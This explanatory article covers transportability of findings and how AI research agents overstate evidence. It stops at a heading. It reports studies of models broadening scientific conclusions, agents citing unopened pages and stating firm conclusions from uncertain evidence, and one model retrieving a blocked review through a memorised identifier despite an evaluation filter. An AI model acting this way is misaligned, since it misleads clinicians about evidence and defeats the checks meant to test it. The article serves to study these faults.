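# How AI agents in medicine, biology and finance apply findings outside the setting where they were validated

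## What makes a conclusion valid in one setting and not in another?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, code or record systems. In medicine, biology and finance, agents now look up findings from clinical trials, laboratory screens or loan repayment histories and turn them into advice about a patient, a gene or a borrower. Each finding holds for the patients, cells or loans that researchers examined, but it may not hold for the case at hand. Epidemiologists and statisticians were studying this problem long before there were agents, and their theory supplies the definitions and mathematics, though most of it never mentions AI.

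A biologist might ask an agent for a drug target in naive CD4 T cells (helper cells of the immune system that have not yet encountered the molecule they recognise) in rheumatoid arthritis. The agent searches gene-activity data and returns a gene. That answer applies to one cell type in one disease, and the same gene may be useless as a target in a liver cell or even in another kind of T cell. A doctor might ask how to treat a 78-year-old with heart disease. The agent reads the record, finds a trial and recommends the drug that did best in it, but the trial tested the drug only in the people who enrolled. A lender might ask for a credit cut-off, the lowest score at which to approve a loan. The agent bases the cut-off on past scores and defaults, which come from one region, one mix of borrowers and one part of the business cycle.

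In *Local verification cannot detect non-transportability*, a preprint on agents that chain evidence together, Mishra (2026) groups therapeutic hypotheses with credit cut-offs because each refers to a context and people routinely apply both outside it. The context, or setting, is the population, cell type, institution, market or period to which a claim refers. A finding's validated setting is the one in which someone has tested it and shown that it holds. Transfer means using the finding in any other setting.

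An agent may use a finding in a new setting, as when it applies the results of a trial of middle-aged patients to a 78-year-old. Or someone may move the agent itself, as when a hospital installs a system that its developer tested only in another country. The first case requires evidence about how the new patients differ from those in the study, while the second requires evidence about how well the agent performs in the new place. Good overall performance there doesn't show that each finding the agent uses applies to the patient at hand, since the agent can still retrieve a trial that enrolled nobody like her.

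### When an effect depends on who receives the treatment

External validity concerns whether a causal relationship still holds when the persons, settings, treatments and outcomes vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes this definition from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *Transporting*, a tutorial on the subject by Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), gives the example of the Physicians' Health Study, which tested aspirin against heart disease in male American doctors. The study's 1988 report raised the question of whether the benefit would extend to doctors who had not joined the study and to American men who were not doctors. Epidemiologists now call extending the result to other doctors a question of generalizability, because the study drew its sample from that population, and extending it to men who were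 not doctors a question of transportability, because the sample did not come from that population.

Effects usually differ between populations because of effect modification, which means that the size or direction of the effect depends on another characteristic, such as age or cell type. Suppose a drug cuts heart attacks and strokes by 10 percentage points in patients under 65 and by 2 points in older patients. In a trial where 80% of patients are under 65, the average benefit is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4 points. In a clinic where only 30% are under 65, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 points. If side effects do harm equivalent to 5 points in both age groups, the drug has a net benefit of 3.4 points in the trial but an expected net harm of 0.6 points in the clinic.

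| Who receives the drug | Fewer events (points) | Harm from side effects (points) | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Patients 65 and over | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Everyone in the trial (80% under 65) | 8.4 | 5 | +3.4 |
| Everyone in the clinic (30% under 65) | 4.4 | 5 | −0.6 |

Treating everyone does good on average in the trial and slight harm in the clinic. The average effect switches from benefit to harm when the share of patients under 65 falls below 37.5%. The trial's result is correct, but an agent makes an error if it uses that result to advise the clinic. Even the correct average for the clinic, 4.4, doesn't describe any individual patient, because younger patients gain from the drug and older ones lose. A doctor who knows the effect for each group would treat only the younger patients.

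Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general formula behind this arithmetic. Their own example concerns a trial in Los Angeles and a target population in New York, where people are older on average:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

In this formula, *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the modifier, in this case age group. The notation *do(x)* means that an experimenter assigns the treatment, as in a randomized trial, instead of leaving the choice to patients and doctors. *P* refers to the study population and *P\** to the target. The first term on the right is the probability of the outcome among treated people in a given age group in the study, the second is the share of the target population in that age group, and the sum runs over all age groups. The drug's effect is the formula's value with the drug minus its value without it.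 The experiment supplies the results for each age group, so the clinic needs only its own age distribution, which it can get from its records.

The calculation is easy, but it depends on four conditions. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets them out in a framework that the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed. First, the study must be sound, which randomization largely ensures. Second, *z* must include every modifier whose distribution differs between the study and the target. Third, the study must have included every kind of patient found in the target. If the clinic treats people over 85 and the trial enrolled none, the formula has no trial results to use for them. Fourth, both places must measure the outcome in the same way, and what happens to people in one must not affect people in the other.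 Webster-Clark and colleagues add that the treatment must be identical, so a drug given with weekly nurse visits in a trial is a different treatment from the same drug posted to the patient's home.

Whether a factor counts as a modifier also depends on how the effect is expressed. Suppose that 40% of younger patients and 8% of older ones would have an event without the drug, and that the drug prevents a quarter of events in both groups. The relative reduction is then the same at both ages, but the absolute reduction is 10 percentage points for younger patients and 2 for older ones, as in the table. If an agent copies "25% fewer events" into its advice, the figure is correct at every age, but the agent can't tell from it whether the benefit exceeds the 5 points of harm. For that, it needs the patient's risk without treatment.

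Webster-Clark and colleagues reweighted a randomized trial of two chemotherapy regimens for breast cancer, which enrolled women between 2002 and 2010, to resemble 46,739 women in a national registry who were diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. Women aged 60 or over made up 25.6% of the trial and 60.1% of the registry. In the trial, the six-year risk of death was 1.3 percentage points higher with paclitaxel than with the older combination of doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide; after reweighting, the gap was 2.4 points. The 95% confidence intervals (−0.5 to 3.2 before, −0.3 to 5.5 after) both include zero, so the result illustrates the method but is poor grounds for choosing a drug. The researchers also had to compromise on the data. The trial had no result for HER2, a tumour protein that guides treatment, in 53% of patients, so they had to merge "negative" with "unknown" before they could compare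 the two populations.

### Selection diagrams and the modifier that nobody measured

Of the four conditions, the one about modifiers is the hardest to defend, because it concerns causes and the data show only frequencies. Pearl and Bareinboim provide a way to write the assumption down so that others can check it. They draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and add a square marker pointing at every variable that may arise differently in the two populations. In the drug example, a marker points at age, because something has brought older people to the clinic. No marker points at the outcome, which means the diagram assumes that a 50-year-old who takes the drug faces the same risk in both places. Someone who doubts this, perhaps because the clinic's patients also take a second medicine, can say which marker is missing. If every variable has a marker, the two populations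 share no known mechanism, and the clinic cannot use the trial's results.

Given such a diagram, Pearl and Bareinboim use a set of algebraic rules, the do-calculus, to rewrite the quantity they want to estimate. If they can rewrite it so that the population differences appear only in terms that can be estimated by observing the target, the result is a valid transport formula. If no such rewriting exists, the transfer is unjustified under those assumptions, because no formula can recover the effect. The test compares a study population with only one target. When an agent chains many comparisons, the evidence can look sound for each pair of settings and still be inconsistent when the chain returns to its starting point.

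The formula for applying a result to a target population depends on the causal diagram. Age comes before treatment, so the formula weights each age group's result by that group's share of the target population. A blood marker that the drug alters, such as cholesterol, lies between treatment and outcome. Weighting by each cholesterol level's share of the whole target population would then give a wrong answer. In the version that Pearl and Bareinboim work through, the correct weights are each level's share among people in the target population who take the drug.

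In another of their cases, neither city records age. Both record how well people speak the language, a skill that affects neither the treatment nor the outcome but is correlated with age. Adjusting for language skill in place of age can give the wrong answer, as the drug example shows (the figures are invented). In the trial, 75% of patients score high on a language test, and 90% of the high scorers and 50% of the low scorers are under 65. The drug therefore prevents 9.2 points of events among high scorers and 6 among low scorers, which averages to 8.4 as before. In the clinic, only 25% score high, so reweighting by language score predicts a benefit of 6.8 points, which is above the 5 points of harm. The true benefit is still 4.4 points, because only 30% of the clinic's patients are under 65 and, at any given score, they are older than the trial's patients. The adjustment lowers the estimate,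 as it should, but not far enough, and the analyst still recommends a drug that does net harm.

A second clinic might have the same language scores for an unrelated reason, such as its patients having grown up speaking another language, while 80% of them are under 65. The trial's original 8.4 is the right figure for that clinic, and the adjustment makes the estimate worse. If age is missing from the records, nobody can tell the two clinics apart by their scores. Measuring age or learning from another source why the scores differ would help, but adding more patients or using a more powerful model on the same records would not.

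Applying a finding elsewhere is easier when the trial recorded the effect modifier and only the target population's data lack it. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) addresses this case. One can vary the modifier's unknown distribution in the target and see how much the estimated effect changes. In the drug example, the benefit ranges from 2 points if every patient in the clinic is 65 or over to 10 points if none is. The decision depends only on whether more than 37.5% of patients are under 65, which the clinic's front-desk staff probably know.

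### Moving the system instead of the finding

When a hospital or a bank installs a system from elsewhere, the relevant test is external validation, which means running the system unchanged on data from a setting other than the one where it was developed. Most experience with this test comes from clinical prediction models, which are older, simpler systems that estimate a patient's risk of an event from the patient's characteristics. Researchers judge these models partly by discrimination, the ability to rank people who will have the event above those who will not, and partly by calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 10% risk to each of a thousand patients, about a hundred of them should have the event. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, advise researchers to expect some miscalibration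 in any new dataset, and more of it when the new data differ more from the development data.

A model can lose its calibration while still ranking patients by risk just as well. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its discrimination showed no steady decline over those years. The model stayed the same while surgery and the patients changed, so the setting can change even when a system is still used in the same place.

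This kind of drift can directly cost a lender money when it uses a credit cut-off. Suppose a lender earns 6 on every loan of 100 that a borrower repays and loses 54 on every default. It breaks even at a default rate of 10%, so it approves anyone with a predicted risk of up to 10%. If the economy worsens and borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% default 15% of the time, the lender loses an average of 3 on each of those loans, even if the model still ranks every applicant in the right order.

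Discrimination can fail too, sometimes because a model has learned patterns specific to the place where it was developed. Van Calster and colleagues report on a deep-learning model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The c-statistic fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases of similar age, sex and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched the cases on the scanner and the urgency of the order. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from the scanner and the urgency of the order, and there is no reason to expect these to be related to fractures in the same way at another hospital.

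Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a model "validated" without qualification, because populations, measurements and periods all vary. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, agree, and note that a tool from one locality may need recalibration in another. The same difficulty is less clearly defined for an agent, which often produces a recommendation instead of a probability, so there may be no calibration to measure. An agent's behaviour also depends on the underlying model, the instructions and the tools, any of which a developer can change quickly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore treats a single study of an AI system as evidence about one configuration, with particular users and tasks, and not about AI in general.

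### Why some transfer is unavoidable

An agent that used findings only where someone had tested them would have almost nothing to use, because every trial enrolled people in the past and the next patient is not one of them. Better sampling does not remove the problem. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* points out that even a random sample of one population gives no assurance about another. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that most researchers run studies so that others can apply the results elsewhere, and that science would stall if nothing carried over. They also complain, fairly, that the older literature consists mainly of "threats", lists of what may go wrong. Authors look prudent when they list threats and invite attack when they state the assumptions under which a transfer is legitimate, but only those assumptions give a doctor anything to act on.

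An agent that refused to advise on anyone outside the original trial would also do harm, especially to the patients whom trials tend to leave out. Adamson and colleagues think evidence transported from other settings is most valuable for rare diseases and underserved populations, where local data are scarce. For any particular transfer, it is therefore useful to ask whether the known differences between the settings matter for this effect, and whether anybody has measured them.

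Sometimes there is no adequate support for applying a finding in a new setting. Adamson and colleagues advise researchers not to attempt the calculation when an essential modifier is missing or the two health systems differ too much. When little is at stake, it may be enough to describe the differences and ask an expert how much they matter. Otherwise, researchers may have to collect new data in the target population. An agent could follow the same advice, provided it has retained information about who took part in the original study and how the effect varied among them. If it has kept "8.4 points" from the trial report but dropped "four in five patients were under 65", neither the agent nor the doctor reading its advice can make the correction. The same problem arises when an agent answers a question about naive CD4 T cells with data on CD4 T cells in general and doesn't mention the switch,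 an error known as silent coarsening.

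## Do research agents state findings more broadly than their sources allow?

In a trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. When Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, summarised the trial's abstract, it called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary's conclusion omits the dose, the placebo comparison, the 26 weeks and the body mass index result, and it adds a claim of safety that isn't in the trial's own conclusion. A doctor could take the summary to mean that dulaglutide beats another drug or still works after two years, but the trial's conclusion covers neither.

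An agent can lose a qualifier like this at several steps. Take the invented heart drug from the previous section, which prevented 8.4 points of events in a trial where 80% of patients were under 65. During retrieval, the agent may see only the few lines that a search engine returns, which give the 8.4 points but not the results by age. During extraction, it may open the full report but copy only the headline figure into its notes. During synthesis, it may have the ages in its notes, combine them with notes on other trials and write that the drug works. Opening more pages would help an agent that relies on search results, but not one that drops the ages while writing. (An agent that keeps every qualifier can still fail to apply a guideline it knows to the patient it is advising, which is a separate fault.)

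### Summaries of a single paper

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, gave models the text to summarise, so retrieval could not have caused any loss in the summaries. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Four were in wide use in January 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Claude 2), and they tested the other six in March 2025 (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek). The source texts were 100 abstracts from medical journals, 100 abstracts from general science journals and 100 full articles on clinical studies.

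Two coders marked a text as "generalized" if its statement of results made a generic claim, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They marked all other texts as "restricted". A generic claim is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective". The present tense counted because the past tense would have limited the result to the people studied. A third person, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them and largely agreed (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

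The table gives the number of generalized conclusions in 100 medical abstracts and in some of the models' summaries of them.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also demanded accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The second request told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, but it made generalized conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstract summaries, it raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of an elephant when told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect. The odds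 were 76% lower at temperature 0, the most predictable setting, than at 0.7.

Summaries were rarely narrower than their sources. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed 3. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but this result is weaker than it sounds because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 40 generalized summaries, while the original abstracts contained 20 generalized conclusions.

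People overstate results too, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for doctors. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones (3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than this ratio of odds suggests. In the table, for example, ChatGPT-4o has about three times as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts, but its odds (65 to 35) are more than seven times theirs (20 to 80). Specialists are also a high standard for the models, because a university press office might well exaggerate more.

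Newer systems have replaced all ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Among those ten, the newer models mostly did worse than the older ones, but the comparison stops at March 2025 and doesn't show how current systems perform.

### How broad should a summary be?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with their source texts but did not judge whether the original conclusions were justified, so a summary that repeats an exaggerated abstract counts as accurate. Exaggerated abstracts may be common in some fields. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 contained a generalized conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical abstracts.

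A summary can match a paper's abstract and still be broader than the full article supports. For example, the abstract might mention only adults with high blood pressure when the trial excluded anyone with diabetes. How broad a summary should be also depends on its purpose. A patient wants to know what a result means for people like her now, and a summary that covers only past participants hardly helps. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified and useful, but they hold that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original. This seems the right standard for an agent's working notes, since deciding later how far the result applies requires the original limits.

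The coding rules are also strict about tense. One of DeepSeek's summaries counted as too broad because it said bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers where the abstract said "was associated", though few doctors would treat anyone differently because of that change.

Wording of this kind modestly affects how broadly readers apply a finding. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate how widely 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and biomedicine applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Across all groups, including two language models that took the same survey, the past tense lowered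 the rating by 0.36 points and a hedge by 0.30, compared with the generic. Past-tense conclusions were also rated very slightly more credible.

Psychologists rated generic conclusions 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.53 points broader. A researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands, and a model that repeats the sentence is unlikely to add the missing limits.

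Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a statistically significant effect of medium size. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, while 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its responses, often on the ground that it is direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's, so the preference isn't common to all models. The model results come from 50 separate chats with each system, so they are repeated measurements of two products, not a sample of language models in general. The ratings also don't show how a model would handle a generic sentence during a longer task.

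### Reports that combine many sources

A research agent usually searches the web, gathers dozens of documents and writes a long report with citations. Even if every citation is accurate, the overall conclusion can be too strong because the agent left out contrary evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies this fault, called claim smoothing, in which an agent states a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the cited evidence supports.

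The study tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets of research tasks. To score a report, a language model first extracts its main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any hedges. A "support agent" then searches the full text of every cited document for evidence that supports each conclusion, while a "skeptic agent" searches the same documents for evidence that contradicts or limits it. The pipeline groups the evidence by topic, and GPT-5 acts as the judge.

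The judge's score depends on the smallest repair that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence:

| Score | Repair that the conclusion needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | An added caveat |
| 3 | A change to its scope, certainty or comparison |
| 4 | Substantial narrowing, or a mixed verdict in place of a clear one |
| 5 | Replacement |

Singha Roy and colleagues call a conclusion materially smoothed if it scores 3 or above and severely smoothed if it scores 4 or above. The next table shows each system's lowest and highest rates across the four datasets, and the share of its cited pages that the system opened.

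| System | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 59–68% | 7–13% | under 1% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
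| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | unknown |

Every system materially smoothed more than 22% of its conclusions on every dataset. Google's Gemini Deep Research did so in 85 to 93% of cases. It also cited the most documents and wrote the longest reports. Neither fact explains much of the smoothing, because within a single system, reports that cited more documents were hardly more smoothed.

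The same faults recurred across systems. In some reports, the agent combined separate findings into a conclusion that no source had tested. In one, it recommended three ways of making a large model cheaper to run and claimed that together they would prevent delays at any scale, although no cited study had combined them. This is like recommending that two drugs be taken together because each worked better than placebo on its own.

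Other reports presented a result from one set-up as a general rule. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that one method of training language models generalizes to new tasks while another tends to memorize, although its own sources included direct evidence that the second method can also generalize. Some conclusions were too final. One stated that a technique for training a model across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the differences between their data, but the cited evidence showed that performance still fell as those differences grew. The judge gave this conclusion a 5. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when the agent was asked which of two approaches was more promising, because it tended to drop qualifications to justify a choice.

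One cause may be that agents cite pages they haven't opened. Luna worked almost entirely from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, and in 45 of its 65 reports on the largest dataset, it had opened none of the pages it cited. Such an agent may never see the paragraph in which a study states its limits. The figures for the two Claude models are less certain because their search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so they may have read more than the counts of opened pages show. QUEST opened a larger share of its cited pages than any other system with a known figure, but it still smoothed heavily. A separate model reads each page and gives QUEST only an extract selected for what it was looking for, which can leave out qualifiers.

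Singha Roy and colleagues tested this cause directly on 61 questions. They turned off web search and gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents cited in their original reports. They also tried new instructions to state the conditions under which each result was shown, report disagreement between sources and not combine separate findings into a stronger claim.

| Materially smoothed conclusions | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
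|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| With the instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| With the full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The agents' reports grew longer and drew only slightly fewer conclusions, so the agents did not achieve this by saying less. The instructions were also far more specific than the request for accuracy that backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but the models in the two studies differ too much to attribute the different results to the wording alone.

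The reliability of these percentages depends on the judge, GPT-5. Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions by the same rubric without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% of the conclusions and came within one point of each other on 96%. GPT-5 agreed with one of them about as often, giving the same score to 56% and coming within one point on 93%. Agreement was weaker at the threshold for material smoothing, a score of 3. The researcher gave 3 or above to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored that high.

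GPT-5 was also more lenient than this researcher towards Luna (mean score 1.71 against 1.96) and harsher towards Gemini (3.04 against 2.71), so the real gap between those systems may be smaller than the table shows. Two other judge models gave higher scores throughout but ranked the three systems they scored in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

The largest dataset is about AI research, and examples from the others concern 5G networks, memory chips and a conjecture in combinatorics. Because the questions are not specifically clinical, rates for medical questions could be higher or lower.

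### Answering health questions without the published review

Comparing a report with its own citations can also miss errors, because an agent that never finds the best trials can reach a conclusion that matches everything it cites and is still wrong. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) instead compares agents' conclusions with Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect the relevant studies on a medical question, appraise their quality and write a short conclusion. The paper's benchmark, SciConBench, turns each review's objectives into a question and uses the review's conclusions as the reference answer. It held 9,214 questions by October 2026. The main experiment used 268 reviews that appeared after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorised the answers.

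An agent with web access could still find the review and copy it. SciConHarness, the software the agents use to search and browse, therefore has a "clean-room" condition that removes search results from Cochrane's websites, results whose titles contain "Cochrane" or match the title of a review, and anything that appeared after the review. It also blocks any web page whose text mentions Cochrane or the review's title. In a hand check of 150 search and browsing results, about 93% of what the filter removed should have been removed, and the filter caught about 97% of what it should have.

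Some leaks remain because an earlier version of a review may have a different title. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retrieved one review from a public database using an identifier it had memorised, and Jung and colleagues then blocked that route.

To score an answer, the pipeline splits it into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A language model then labels each fact as supported by the review, contradicted by it or neither. Suppose that an answer contains *n* facts, of which *S* are supported and *C* contradicted, and that it covers *s* of the *m* facts in the reference conclusion. Factual precision *P*, factual recall *R* and their harmonic mean, factual F1, are then:

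$$P = \frac{S}{n}\left(1-\frac{C}{n}\right), \qquad R = \frac{s}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer with 20 facts, of which 9 are supported and 1 contradicted, has a precision of 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.43. If it covers 3 of the 10 reference facts, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is about 0.35. A system's overall score is the average F1 over all questions. The model that assigns the labels is imperfect, but it agreed with two doctors about as often as they agreed with each other (roughly 70% of the time for precision and 85% for recall).

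OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.337 in the clean room, the highest of the eight original systems, which date from 2025. The reference conclusions score 0.95 under the same procedure, so the scoring accounts for little of the shortfall. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on a newer set of 185 reviews, while six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The two sets contain different questions, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress.

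Much of the agents' apparent skill outside the clean room comes from finding the review, which contains the experts' conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 from memory and 0.382 with unrestricted web tools. In the clean room, where it could read the underlying studies but not the experts' conclusion, it scored only 0.297.

A low F1 does not by itself show that an agent overgeneralizes, because the score also falls when an answer omits something or adds a true statement that is not in the review. Contradictions are better evidence of error, and depending on the system, 45% to 84% of answers contained at least one. But longer answers have more room for error. GPT-5.1's answers from memory averaged 47 facts, and the reviews contradicted only about 4% of them. Still, one wrong fact can change a treatment decision if it reverses the direction of an effect. Jung and colleagues report that models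 often reversed effects, misjudged the quality of the evidence, and drew overly broad conclusions that did not distinguish between outcomes.

Doctors in practice can read the Cochrane review, so Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to consumer products without filtering it out. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that many American clinicians use, scored 0.522, and Google's AI Overview scored 0.384. About half of OpenEvidence's answers contradicted the review at least once, although the review was available online.

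Jung and colleagues also examined 20 agent logs to see where the errors arose. In 18, the agent made errors in synthesizing the evidence, such as stating a firm conclusion when the evidence was very uncertain or giving an effect size that appeared in none of the sources it had retrieved. In 6, it failed to find or select the right sources. The sample is small, and Singha Roy and colleagues show that access to full documents helps. But the health agents overstated the certainty of the evidence even though they had been told to describe its limits and to say when it was weak or inconsistent.

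## Do biological agents keep to the cell type and disease they were asked about?

When a biologist asks an agent for a new drug target, there is usually no expert review to consult. The agent has to choose databases, run code on gene activity measurements and name a gene, and it can easily lose track of the cell type as it does so.

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but each type uses only some of them. A drug that blocks a protein helps only if the cells that drive the disease make that protein and depend on it. If healthy cells elsewhere depend on it too, the drug may harm them. A gene can also look important in a sample of inflamed tissue because a common cell type uses it heavily, even when a rarer type causes the damage. In *Medea*, a preprint on an agent of the same name, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that agents that lose track of the context tend to pick genes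 typical of abundant cells.

### Broader cells and unsuitable tools

The simplest way to lose the cell type is silent coarsening, as when data on CD4 T cells in general stand in for data on naive ones. Mishra gives a formula for the resulting error, which in slightly simpler notation is:

$$\text{error} = \theta_c - \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k$$

Here *θ* with the subscript *c* is the true value for the cell type in the question. The sum is the average over all the subtypes *k* in the broader group, each weighted by its share *w* of the cells. Suppose that a disease changes a gene's activity as follows (the figures are invented):

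| Cells | Share of CD4 T cells | Rise in the gene's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50% | 0 |
| Effector memory (veterans of an earlier infection) | 30% | 2 |
| Regulatory (which restrain the others) | 20% | 5 |
| All CD4 T cells | 100% | 1.6 |

The agent reports a rise of 1.6, but the true figure for naive cells is 0. Measuring ten times as many CD4 T cells would make the 1.6 more precise and bring it no closer to 0. As Mishra puts it, the agent's answer is correct for the broad group and leaves the narrow question unanswered. (In Mishra's simulation, coarsening 30% of questions made 9% of answers harmful even though everything else worked perfectly.)

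The remedy depends on how researchers collected the data. Single-cell methods measure each cell, so an agent can average the naive cells alone. Bulk methods grind up a whole sample and measure the mixture, so nobody can recover the naive cells' value from that one number.

Using a broader category than the one asked about is sometimes reasonable. If a dataset contains only forty naive CD4 T cells, the average over all CD4 T cells may be a better guess than a very noisy figure for those forty. A careful scientist would disclose the substitution so that the biologist could decide whether to pay for a better measurement.

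Agents also use tools that don't fit the question. Sui and colleagues describe agents that apply single-cell tools to bulk data or query a database of pathways (chains of interacting molecules) built for an unrelated tissue. CD4 T cells in general at least include the naive ones, but a liver database may contain no T cells. The software often gives no error or warning. An agent can compare patients with healthy people of very different ages, get a list of "disease genes" that partly reflects age, and use it in the next step.

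An agent can get each cell type right and still go wrong when it combines them. Thomas (2026), in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, reports that Arijit Chakravarty, a drug-development researcher, uses the word "frankencells" for diagrams that join pathways from different papers. Every arrow in such a diagram can be correct even though no single cell would contain all the pathways.

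### How Medea checks the context

The Zitnik Lab at Harvard designed Medea partly to prevent these errors. Medea has four modules and can use 20 tools, including gene databases, cancer screens and machine-learning models. It runs on an ordinary language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the published tests.

The planning module drafts a list of steps, each with a tool, its inputs and the expected output. A context check extracts the tools and settings from the plan and confirms that the tools exist. If a tool has its own checker, the context check uses it to verify that the tool covers the requested cell type and disease. In a separate integrity check, a language model reviews the plan for vague steps, misused tools, wrong settings, invented elements and faulty logic. If the plan fails either check, the planning module revises it.

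When a tool doesn't cover the requested cell type, a language model recommends alternatives that the tool does cover. This is sensible, but it could introduce the error that the check is meant to catch. If the tool has no naive CD4 T cells, the nearest alternative may well be CD4 T cells in general. The biologist will know about the switch only if Medea includes it in the final report.

The analysis module turns the plan into code. It checks the code before running it, limits each run to ten minutes, and repairs the code if it crashes. Code can run without crashing and still not do the analysis that was requested, so another language model compares the output with the plan and the original request. It also checks that the program has logged where its data came from.

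The literature module searches two large indexes of scientific papers. A language model reads each paper's title, abstract and catalogue data, records the species, disease and cell type, and marks the paper as relevant or not. Another program, OpenScholar, summarises the relevant papers. A study that names its exact cell type only in the methods section could be wrongly marked as relevant or irrelevant.

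Finally, a panel of three language models compares the arguments from the analysis module, the literature module and the backbone model's memory. Each panellist picks the argument it finds best and gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and the confidences behind each argument are added up. If two panellists pick the analysis with a confidence of 0.4 each and the third picks the literature with 0.9, the literature leads by 0.9 to 0.8. Without a consensus, the panel debates for up to two more rounds by default. Medea can also abstain when the evidence is too weak.

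The panellists don't receive the full evidence. Medea first condenses each argument to about 300 words, which can remove a qualifier about the cell type, as can also happen when a research agent writes up its notes. Sui and colleagues also acknowledge that the panellists may share errors. If all three link a gene to "T cells" in general, their debate won't bring up naive T cells specifically.

### Choosing a target for a named cell type

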